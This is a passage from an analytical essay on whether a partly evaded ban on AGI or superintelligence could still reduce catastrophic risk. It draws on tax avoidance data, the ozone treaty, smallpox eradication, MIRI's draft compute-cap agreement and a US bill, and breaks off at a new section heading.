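A partly avoided ban can still work well if damage grows with the amount of prohibited activity, because each violation it prevents reduces the damage. It works much less well if one successful violation can cause the whole disaster. Hernandez's warning about a ban that is "80% avoided" depends on artificial general intelligence being a danger of this second kind.

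### Hernandez's argument

In September 2025, Hernandez published *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, which criticizes campaigners who define AGI as any AI that could lead to human extinction. She first objects that such a ban would act too late, because a court could be sure that a system met the definition only after it had killed everyone. Some laws already apply before any harm occurs. Under the EU's data protection law, for example, regulators can fine a company for weak security even if nobody has broken in.

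A commenter doubted that campaigners define AGI by its outcome, since most of the proposals the commenter had heard of restrict chips or training compute. The commenter said the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes banning anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips. Hernandez conceded that her claim was probably too broad, but said she often heard campaigners use the extinction definition.

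She argues that an AGI ban needs an exact definition, even though courts use imprecise ones all the time. Courts can manage with imprecise definitions of murder and manslaughter, she says, because society can survive a mistake about which one a killing was, and because the threat of prison keeps people from testing where the line is. She expects legislators to model an AGI ban on the EU's AI Act, which prohibits practices such as social scoring and punishes violations mainly with fines. The act stops companies from selling or using the prohibited systems, but not from building them.

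A company breaks these prohibitions by putting a banned system on the market, even if the system has not yet hurt anyone, so Hernandez goes too far when she writes that they take effect only once the harm is measurable. Her point about building still matters, because a dangerous AGI might do its damage before anyone tried to sell it. The act's largest fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Few companies could ignore that, but one that expected AGI to earn it trillions might decide to pay the fine.

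She gives corporate tax as an example of what happens next. Multinationals arrange their affairs to stay just within the law, using structures that small firms cannot afford, and have audited accounts to prove that they complied. She writes that they escape "maybe 80%" of the law's intended effect, and concludes that the world cannot accept an AGI ban that works this badly. As well as precise thresholds, she wants penalties that a company cannot write off as a business expense.

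### How much tax multinationals escape

Hernandez offers the 80 per cent as an illustration and cites no measurement for it. Economists' estimates of a related figure, the share of profits that multinationals move to tax havens, are much lower.

Companies shift profits mainly through trade within their own group. Suppose a German subsidiary earns €12 million a year and pays tax at 30 per cent, or €3.6 million. Its parent moves a patent to a subsidiary in a country with a 10 per cent rate, and the German company pays that subsidiary €10 million a year to use it. The group now pays €0.6 million in Germany and €1 million in the other country. It has shifted 83 per cent of the profit and cut its tax by 56 per cent.

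Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, estimated total profit shifting by comparing foreign and local companies within each tax haven. In Ireland in 2015, foreign companies reported about $8 of profit for every dollar of wages, while local ones reported about 50 cents. Tørsløv and colleagues treated nearly all of the difference as profit earned elsewhere, and calculated that any heavier use of machinery by foreign companies could explain at most a tenth of it. They concluded that multinationals shifted 36 per cent of the profits they made outside their home countries, with an upper bound of 43 per cent. American companies shifted more than half of theirs and other companies about a quarter.

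Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, applied the same method to later years and put the share at 34 per cent in 2023. That was about 7 per cent of all corporate profits, and it cost governments 8 per cent of their corporate tax revenue. The share had risen from 4 per cent in 1975, peaked just before the American tax reform of 2018 and then declined slightly. Garcia-Bernardo and Janský (2021) used reports that multinationals file for each country and found over $850 billion in 2017, compared with the $616 billion estimated for 2015. The difference may come from the data and methods as much as from any real increase.

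None of these estimates measures how much of a tax law's intended effect companies escape, partly because governments want different things. Ireland, for example, wants the profits that Germany loses. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, criticised an early version of the estimate by Tørsløv and colleagues for confusing ordinary tax competition between developed countries with evasion. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* puts profit shifting to shell companies in a grey zone between avoidance and evasion. But these disagreements are mainly about how much of the shifting is wrong, and even if all of it were, the total would be far below 80 per cent.

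Individual companies can avoid much more tax than the average multinational. Google's effective rate was 2 per cent in one year, while the main British rate has not been below 19 per cent since the company was founded, so by that measure Google avoided about nine-tenths of the tax. Hernandez's figure is therefore believable for a company with excellent advisers but too high for multinationals as a group. Such a company may be the better comparison for an AGI ban, because only a few rich companies can afford to build the largest models.

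The tax example also partly supports her view that vague lines invite avoidance. Tax authorities are supposed to check that companies in the same group charge each other what they would charge a stranger. Gidron and colleagues note that this principle is often poorly defined for things like patents, which may have no outside buyer to compare with. But they also blame tax agencies' lack of capacity, which a clearer rule would only partly solve.

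### Three meanings of 80 per cent

Hernandez calls a ban 80 per cent avoided when companies escape 80 per cent of its effect, so it achieves a fifth of what it was meant to. Others use similar language for a ban that stops 80 per cent of the dangerous activity, four times as much as in Hernandez's sense, or one that 80 per cent of developers obey.

A company can comply fully with a rule and still escape most of its effect, as Nvidia did with the American chip rule of 2022. Counting the developers who stop can also be misleading. If eight of ten developers stop but the other two were doing 70 per cent of the work, the ban has stopped only 30 per cent of the activity.

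The discussion under Hernandez's post moves between these meanings without marking the change. Hernandez was worried about companies that comply on paper. One commenter asked what a "(mostly) successful" technology ban looks like, and gave the example of nuclear weapons, which a small number of states have acquired and none has used since 1945. The commenter was measuring success by the states that did not acquire the weapons and the disasters that did not happen, not by how much of a ban's effect a clever company can escape. A reader who assumed that both were discussing the same 80 per cent would overestimate their disagreement.

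### Proportional harm and single-breach harm

Harm is proportional when each additional unit of the prohibited activity does roughly the same damage. If 100 factories each release enough smoke to cause ten deaths a year, closing 80 of them prevents 800 of the 1,000 annual deaths. Closing them does not make the remaining 20 more harmful. The harm from most pollution and tax avoidance is roughly proportional, so governments can tolerate a good deal of avoidance while they improve the rules.

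Single-breach harm is harm that one successful violation is enough to cause. Suppose ten developers are trying to build a system that would cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of succeeding within some fixed period. The chance that all ten fail is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 per cent, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 99.9 per cent. If a ban stops eight of them, the chance that the remaining two both fail is 25 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe is then still 75 per cent, so stopping 80 per cent of the developers removes only about a quarter of the risk.

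The last few developers matter most. Stopping the ninth lowers the chance from 75 to 50 per cent, about as much as stopping the first eight combined. Stopping the tenth lowers it to zero.

With n developers who each have a chance p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The smaller p is, the more a partial ban achieves:

| Each developer's chance | Chance of a catastrophe with ten developers | With two developers | Share of the risk removed |
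|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost 100% | 99% | 1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 75% | 25% |
| 20% | 89% | 36% | 60% |
| 10% | 65% | 19% | 71% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 79% |

When each developer has a high chance of succeeding, several would probably have succeeded without the ban, so stopping most of them still leaves somebody who does. When each has a 1 per cent chance, two would rarely both succeed, so each developer adds its own small amount to the total risk and single-breach harm behaves almost like proportional harm.

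But small individual chances are not enough to make the benefit proportional if there are very many developers. If a thousand developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. Stopping 800 of them, or 80 per cent, lowers this to 18 per cent, which removes about 71 per cent of the risk. The benefit is close to proportional only if the expected number of successes, n × p, is well below one.

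The cost of building a dangerous system therefore matters. The commenter who asked about successful bans said that governments can control the few data centres that are big enough if superintelligence needs training runs many times larger than today's, but that almost anyone might manage to build it if it needs only a better algorithm. The commenter recalled that about four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, university researchers could add similar abilities to an existing model for less than $5,000.

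A partly avoided ban also removes a smaller share of the risk over longer periods. If two developers each have a 1 per cent chance of success each year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2 per cent in one year and, if nothing changes, 63 per cent over 50 years. With ten developers, the chances are about 10 per cent and 99 per cent. A ban that cuts the number of developers from ten to two therefore removes nearly 80 per cent of the risk in its first year but only about 36 per cent over 50 years, although it also makes the catastrophe likely to come later.

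### What the ten-developer example assumes

The example assumes that the developers' chances are equal, which they rarely are. Suppose two leading companies have a 50 per cent chance each and eight smaller ones have 5 per cent each. Together they have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. If only the eight smaller companies obey the ban, the chance is still 75 per cent. If only the two leaders obey, it falls to 34 per cent. The ban therefore achieves far more when the two leaders obey than when the eight smaller companies do, so the number of companies obeying is a very poor proxy for the ban's effect.

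It also assumes that developers succeed or fail independently, but in practice they all read the same research. In an extreme case, a method has a 50 per cent chance of working, and if it works, every developer who tries it will succeed. The chance of a catastrophe is then 50 per cent whether ten developers try it or two, so stopping eight of them does not reduce the risk.

Finally, the ban might change the chance that each developer who ignores it causes a catastrophe. Hernandez told another commenter that she feared companies would move their most dangerous work to countries with looser rules. If staff and chips from the eight stopped companies went to the other two and raised their chances from 50 to 70 per cent each, the overall chance of a catastrophe would be 91 per cent. The ban could also lower their chances, because the two would have fewer published ideas to borrow and less competition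 to push them. If their chances fell to 30 per cent each, the overall chance would be 51 per cent.

This comparison of the three meanings of 80 per cent uses the same example. It assumes that a perfect ban would lower every developer's chance from 50 per cent to zero and that a developer's chance falls in proportion to its activity. If all ten developers avoid 80 per cent of the ban's effect, each keeps a 40 per cent chance.

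| What the ban achieves | Damage left if harm is proportional | Chance of a catastrophe if one breach is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 99.9% |
| Developers escape 80% of its effect | 80% | 99.4% |
| Eight of the ten developers stop | 20% | 75% |
| All ten cut their activity by 80% | 20% | 65% |

Hernandez is right that a ban 80 per cent avoided, in her sense of the phrase, would give almost no protection against single-breach harm, at least where each developer's chance of causing it is high. Her conclusion doesn't apply to a ban that stops 80 per cent of developers or activity, because the figure then means something different. Such a ban lowers the danger by 25 to 35 percentage points, though a great deal remains.

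### The leak in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a ban that kept working despite a serious breach. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. One of the most important was CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used in refrigeration and insulating foam. All countries were supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment would keep leaking the gas, but less each year.

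By 2013 the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than before, although it should have been falling faster. Scientists reported in 2018 that somebody was probably making it again. NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the two monitoring networks, estimated that emissions averaged 56,000 tonnes a year from 2008 to 2012 and then rose to about 70,000. Each figure is uncertain by about 10,000 tonnes.

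Measurements at thirteen remote stations around the world showed that CFC-11 emissions had increased, but not where. To find the source, researchers measured the gas in plumes of pollution passing two stations in eastern Asia and used the wind to trace it back. Emissions from eastern China had roughly doubled, from 7,000 to 15,000 tonnes a year, mainly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. Other gases connected with making CFC-11 had also increased there, which pointed to new production as the cause, probably for use in insulating foam.

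The breach then shrank quickly. Global emissions fell to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, and those from eastern China to 5,000. In NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, Matthew Rigby, one of the researchers, calls the speed of the reversal "extremely surprising". NOAA expects the effect on the ozone layer to be small if the reductions last. The extra gas should add at most 2.5 per cent to the ozone-depleting chlorine in the atmosphere. Atmospheric modellers calculated that continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would have delayed the recovery of Antarctic ozone by well over a decade.

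The treaty could survive several years of cheating because the damage was roughly proportional to the amount emitted. CFC-11 emissions peaked at roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, and even in the worst years of the breach they were about 80 per cent lower. The illegal factories added to the damage but did not cancel the cuts everyone else had made. The gas also mixes through the whole atmosphere, so monitoring stations could detect the emissions even when factory owners hid production from inspectors.

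The breach may not be completely over. The new foam will leak for decades. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) reports that researchers had found the source of at least half of the unexpected emissions but could not tell whether all such emissions had stopped. Large parts of the world have no monitoring station nearby. In September 2026, the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

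A legal exemption may do more harm than the cheating did, even if no factory owner breaks the rules or looks for a way round them. The treaty lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, because negotiators expected only 0.5 per cent to escape and this use to decline. Instead, this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports an estimate that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073.

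Even so, countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances, and the benefit is visible in a bad year. Unusual winds over the Antarctic made the 2026 ozone hole the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, said it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak (The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026)).

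### Smallpox and the last chain of infection

Illegal CFC-11 does not multiply and eventually breaks down, whereas one case of smallpox can lead to thousands. Smallpox eradication was a health campaign, not a legal ban, but it faced the same problem because the virus could return from any chain of infection that the campaign missed.

The World Health Organization's early goal was to vaccinate 80 per cent of people in each affected country. Suppose each patient would infect five others in a population with no immunity. If 80 per cent are immune, each patient infects one person on average, and the disease neither grows nor dies out. At 90 per cent it dies out. But a country that reaches 90 per cent overall may have a crowded district where only half the people are immune, and there each patient still infects 2.5 others on average. Parts of India reported reaching the 80 per cent target but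 still had outbreaks.

Health workers succeeded by also searching for the remaining cases. They isolated each patient they found and vaccinated the people around them, which could stop an outbreak even where vaccination rates were low. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

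Before then, one traveller could undo any country's progress. Yugoslavia had been free of smallpox for about four decades when a pilgrim brought it back from Iraq in 1972. It infected 175 people and killed 35, and the government vaccinated about 18 million to stop it. In 1978, after the last natural case, Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, died of smallpox after working in a building where a laboratory kept the virus.

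Partial success against smallpox was still very valuable. Deaths fell roughly in proportion to cases, so a country that cut its cases by 80 per cent prevented about 80 per cent of its deaths. But it had to keep vaccinating and guarding against imported cases until the disease was gone everywhere.

Outbreaks such as Yugoslavia's also ended because people could contain a breach after it happened. Smallpox causes an obvious rash, and the vaccine worked even when given shortly after exposure. A single breach can cause the whole harm only if nobody can stop what follows, so the case for treating AGI as a single-breach danger depends on how well people could contain a dangerous system once it existed. Hernandez assumes that they could not.

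### The lowest dike

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the standard account of what he called weakest-link public goods, which depend on the worst contribution, in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low, round island divided into wedges, with each owner responsible for the dike along their own piece of coast. If nine owners build dikes three metres high and one builds a dike of one metre, a two-metre flood covers the whole island, even though the average height is 2.8 metres. For most public goods, such as clean air, it is more accurate to add up what everyone contributes.

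Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies this distinction to international cooperation, treating smallpox eradication as a weakest-link good and ozone protection as one that depends on countries' combined effort. The record fits this classification, since cheating in two Chinese provinces slowed the ozone layer's recovery slightly, whereas an uncontrolled outbreak in Somalia could have undone the eradication of smallpox.

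When a single breach is enough to cause the harm, a ban resembles Hirshleifer's island, where the flood is certain to come in over the lowest dike and the nine good dikes protect no one. But a developer who ignores a ban may fail to build what it prohibits, so stopping eight developers out of ten still removes some of the risk. The more likely the other two are to succeed, the less it helps to stop the eight. The same applies to countries if companies can move, as Hernandez fears, because the country with the loosest enforcement then determines how well all the others are protected.

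An advantage of weakest-link goods is that nobody gains by being the exception, since an owner who builds a low dike floods their own land. Barrett found a similar incentive in smallpox eradication. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had good reason to do so too, but it usually lacked money or peace. Other countries could solve much of the problem by paying for vaccine and sending staff.

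An AI developer that expects to profit from a breach has different incentives. It may believe that its own system would be safe, and its competitors' restraint makes going ahead more attractive by reducing competition. Helping such a developer to comply would not be enough, since it does not want to comply. Barrett distinguishes weakest-link goods from agreements in which all countries must hold back from something, such as testing nuclear weapons.

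The commenter who compared AGI with nuclear weapons thought these incentives might change. The commenter wrote that a country that alone has nuclear weapons can win a war with them, but that being the only one with a superintelligence nobody understands would be more like being the only one with a highly infectious airborne Ebola. If governments and companies came to believe this, each would have the dike owner's reason to comply. But the commenter also noted that several AI companies' leaders had said they planned to build superintelligence this decade.

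## Would a partly avoided ban on superintelligence be worth having?

A partly avoided ban on superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) would probably be worth having if researchers used the delay to make such AI safer, and if the people who broke the ban were not much more reckless than the people it stopped. The protection would not last, because anyone who trained a dangerous model in secret could copy it, and violators would need fewer chips each year as methods improved. People who think the danger is tiny, or who fear the powers needed to enforce a ban, have reasons to oppose even one that works.

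### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of an agreement that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join.

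The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 operations. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to submit its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country's inspectors could refuse. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and published many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models but limits further training of them to 10^23 operations.

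Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

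The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because developers could otherwise keep improving their models without using more computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as safety testing, medical technology and self-driving cars. If a country persisted in building superintelligence, members could start with sanctions and escalate to disrupting the project.

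The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Hernandez criticises this kind of definition, but nobody would have to prove in court that a system meets it, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the ban therefore depends on the numerical limits.

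### Why the limit is so low

A run of 10^24 operations would cost only about a million dollars. DeepSeek's V3 used more than three times as much computation, and California's law imposes duties only above 10^26 operations.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that a limit on capabilities would be better in principle but might take effect too late. Nobody knows how much computation training a superintelligence would take. Scaling laws are formulas that estimate how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but they don't show which abilities will appear, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where braking is sensible.

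MIRI expects that any such agreement will take one or two years to come into effect, and that developers will learn to do more with 10^24 operations in that time. It calls the limit a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence below it with the methods available when the agreement begins.

The low limit makes enforcement harder. A run of 10^26 operations might occupy 100,000 chips, but a run of 10^24 might need only 1,000, which are much easier to hide. The low limit also affects many more people. If cost rises in proportion to computation, developers would need approval for runs costing as little as $10,000, so a small university project could depend on the consent of two foreign governments.

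Officials could change the limits without renegotiating the agreement. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, such as after a new discovery, but the old limit would return after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved the change.

### The bill in Congress

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

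The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the target as a system that exceeds human ability. The summary's definition is wider because it also covers a system that only matches humans, which is closer to artificial general intelligence. The summary contains no test for whether a model matches humans, so a prosecutor might argue that existing models already do in a broad range of tasks, while a company would point to the tasks at which its model still fails.

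The bill also has a numerical limit. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that it would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a new federal department had a process for reviewing them. This limit is ten times the draft agreement's. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, some people who recklessly violated the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate. The bill was still in committee.

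### How a fixed cap ages

The faster training methods improve, the sooner a fixed limit on training compute stops being useful. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a training run of 10^24 operations would match a run of 10^26 by today's methods after 4.2 years at the slowest (log 100 ÷ log 3) and 1.1 years at the fastest.

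The limit on unmonitored chips weakens over time in the same way. If efficiency triples each year, then after two and a half years a single H100 will be able to do work that takes 16 today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a 10^24 run matches today's 10^26 run | Years until one H100 does the work of 16 today |
|---|---|---|
| 60 times | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 2.5 |
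| 1.5 times | 11 | 7 |
| 1.2 times | 25 | 15 |

The last two rows are lower than any estimate Barnett cites. They show what restrictions on research might achieve if they worked. Past gains came from researchers who were free to publish and had more chips to experiment with every year, so progress would probably slow under a ban.

How long the cap remains effective depends more on the rate of progress in efficiency than on where the cap is set. Setting it at 10^23 instead of 10^24 would make it last about two years longer if efficiency tripled each year, but less than seven months longer if efficiency rose 60-fold a year. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Another invention like that could undermine the cap with little warning.

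Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. A compute limit can therefore last for decades only if the restrictions on research also hold, and those are much harder to check. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but they can't easily tell whether a few scientists at a military site are working on a better algorithm. The Soviet biological weapons programme was far larger and stayed secret for years.

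An ageing cap does not become dangerous immediately. Models trained with more than 10^26 operations already exist, and a new model that equalled them would add little danger beyond spreading their abilities to more developers. The draft's low limit leaves some time before new models overtake the existing ones. MIRI judged that the leading models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but that was before OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks. A cap that lets developers catch up with today's leading models is therefore less reassuring than it would have been in 2025.

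### Why one trained model could be enough

The best argument that leaks would be fatal is that nobody can reliably get rid of a model once it has been trained. Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that a cluster of just a few can run it. The largest published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, so a model of that size could run on a cluster that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored.

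During ordinary training, developers spread copies of the model across different chips and save versions of it along the way. An inspector can watch a company erase a disk but can't confirm that no other copy exists. Even a government that had deleted everything would struggle to prove it to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. It is also a problem for the bill in Congress, which would have the new federal department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

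A model that could do AI research would further weaken the ban even if it posed no direct threat. Its owners could use it to find more efficient training methods, which would make the compute cap outdated sooner. Restrictions on human researchers would then achieve much less.

Breaches are easier to reverse if they happen before a dangerous model exists. Barnett rates cheating on chip monitoring as reversible, hidden chips as difficult but not impossible to deal with, and both algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A ban could therefore recover from a good deal of smuggling if inspectors found the chips before anyone finished training a dangerous model with them.

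MIRI's figures give an idea of how long inspectors would have. If 16 H100s take 730 days to perform 10^24 operations, then 1,000 would need just over three years to perform 10^26, and 10,000 would need about four months. The Center for a New American Security's lowest estimate is that 10,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Those chips were of various kinds and presumably went to many buyers, but a government that collected a similar number in one place could finish a large run quickly.

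### What a leaky ban buys

A ban that cannot prevent a disaster forever may still delay it. Suppose, for illustration, that without a ban there is a 20 per cent chance each year that somebody builds a superintelligence that causes a catastrophe. If a ban removes four-fifths of that risk, the chance falls to 4 per cent a year. Over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe is 89 per cent without the ban (1 − 0.8^10) and 34 per cent with it (1 − 0.96^10).

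If nothing else changes, the chance of a catastrophe under the ban reaches 71 per cent after thirty years. The ban extends the time before a catastrophe becomes more likely than not from about three years to seventeen. Those extra years would be worth a lot even if the catastrophe eventually came, because billions of people would live through them.

They would be worth much more if researchers used them to learn how to build superintelligence safely. If researchers succeeded within ten years, and everyone then used their method, the total risk would stay at 34 per cent instead of rising to 89.

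This protection would weaken as the cap aged. If the yearly risk under the ban were 4 per cent for the first five years and 8 per cent for the next five, the ten-year risk would be 46 per cent.

Leaks also affect how long governments should wait before ending the ban. Suppose a careful international project could build a superintelligence today with a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If the ban has a 4 per cent chance of leaking each year, waiting another year makes sense only if safety research reduces that 50 per cent by more than about 2 percentage points (0.5 × 0.04 ÷ 0.96). Without leaks, a much smaller improvement would justify the wait.

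Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, makes a related calculation in an essay on restraining AI. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by enough, and he puts the reduction needed between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks research could easily achieve that for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. His calculation assumes that everyone obeys the pause, so the target is too low for a pause that some developers avoid.

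### How long the delay might last

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Both estimates are for reaching today's frontier, and nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is.

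Carlsmith considers a rogue developer with far fewer chips than the leaders. He uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, which is close to Barnett's lower figure. If the leaders stopped, a developer with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. At Barnett's upper figure, it would take about seven months and just over a year, respectively.

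Progress might slow in a pause, since fewer people would do research and they would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing a dangerous system for at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer. He expects the first years to be the most valuable, because safety researchers would make the easiest discoveries then.

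Whether a few years would be enough depends on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want governments to prepare for a halt of decades. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes using the time to make humans more intelligent, so they can solve the problem themselves. Carlsmith thinks this would probably take more than a decade. He would rather use AI systems to speed up safety research, which might produce results before the ban failed.

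That choice also affects what the ban should allow. Research on today's most capable models may be the quickest way to learn how to control them, but people can also learn from it how to build stronger ones. A strict halt lowers that risk but slows research on control.

### How a leaky ban could make things worse

A ban could give governments false confidence. If officials believed nobody was building superintelligence, they might stop funding safety research or preparing for an accident, which would leave them less ready if a secret project succeeded. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day suspect such a project and have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

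The ban might also stop the careful developers and leave the careless ones. Carlsmith gives an example with two rival countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent. If the other does, it is 60 per cent, and if neither rushes, it is 10 per cent. On these figures, stopping is safer for your country than rushing ahead if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the rival also stops, so even a ban that would probably fail to stop the rival could reduce the risk of extinction.

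That result depends on the small difference between 50 and 60. If the rival were so careless that its superintelligence had a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction, the rival would need to have at least a 50 per cent chance of holding back. The calculation also ignores who would rule the world if humanity survived. Carlsmith worries that restraint could let authoritarian countries overtake democratic ones and gain lasting dominance, and he thinks people concerned about AI safety have sometimes been too quick to dismiss this risk.

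*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no government would want to build superintelligence if it understood that doing so was suicide. Governments that did understand could threaten the others, and use military force if necessary. The supplement notes that North Korea built nuclear weapons illegally but has never used them against its enemies, and that humanity has avoided a large nuclear war for eighty years.

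The nuclear record is less encouraging if building a superintelligence is itself the disaster. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, whereas a single superintelligence of the kind MIRI fears would be enough to kill everyone. The reply also assumes leaders will agree about the danger. As the supplement acknowledges, a leader who expected a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of death might go ahead.

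Ending a ban carelessly could waste most of what it had gained. Suppose the risk is 4 per cent a year for ten years, and then the agreement collapses and everyone rushes to use the chips and ideas that have built up. If the risk jumps to 40 per cent a year for the next five years, the total risk over the fifteen years is 95 per cent, almost the same as the 96 per cent from a steady 20 per cent a year with no ban.

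### Power, lost benefits and the sceptics

The powers needed to stop people from evading a ban may themselves be dangerous. Carlsmith writes that high confidence that nobody was doing secret AI research would require frightening levels of surveillance. He also worries that a ban would concentrate control of AI in one project or one dominant country. Approving safe projects could also be hard, because a country would have to show its most valuable secrets to inspectors who might pass them to a rival. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their system, but argue that the alternative is worse because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence.

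Even a perfectly enforced ban would delay medical and scientific advances that more capable AI might bring. Carlsmith describes a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who concluded that the best pause for people alive today would generally last a few years at most. This holds even if the initial danger is very high, because the best length depends on how quickly the danger falls. Carlsmith objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, who would lose everything from extinction but relatively little from a delay.

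People who think the danger is small will judge a ban differently. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most gave a lower figure. If the yearly risk of extinction were 0.1 per cent instead of 20 per cent, a ban that removed four-fifths of that risk would reduce the ten-year risk from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving about 64 million lives. About 600 million people die in ten years. If safe superintelligence could have prevented more than about a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to more deaths than the ban prevented. This again leaves out future generations.

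Others object to international control whatever the odds. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but a ban would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both. If the Sanders and Casar bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

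## How can lawmakers make avoidance harder?

Lawmakers can make avoidance harder by judging conduct on its purpose as well as its form, banning whole classes of products, requiring permission in advance, and making a breach cost more than it earns. None of these remedies prevents all avoidance, and most also burden firms that never planned to avoid the rules. The best statistical evidence comes from tax, where general anti-avoidance rules seem to reduce avoidance without ending it. Language models may make loopholes much easier to find, but lawmakers can use the same models to check a draft law for loopholes before passing it.

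### Exact rules and broad standards

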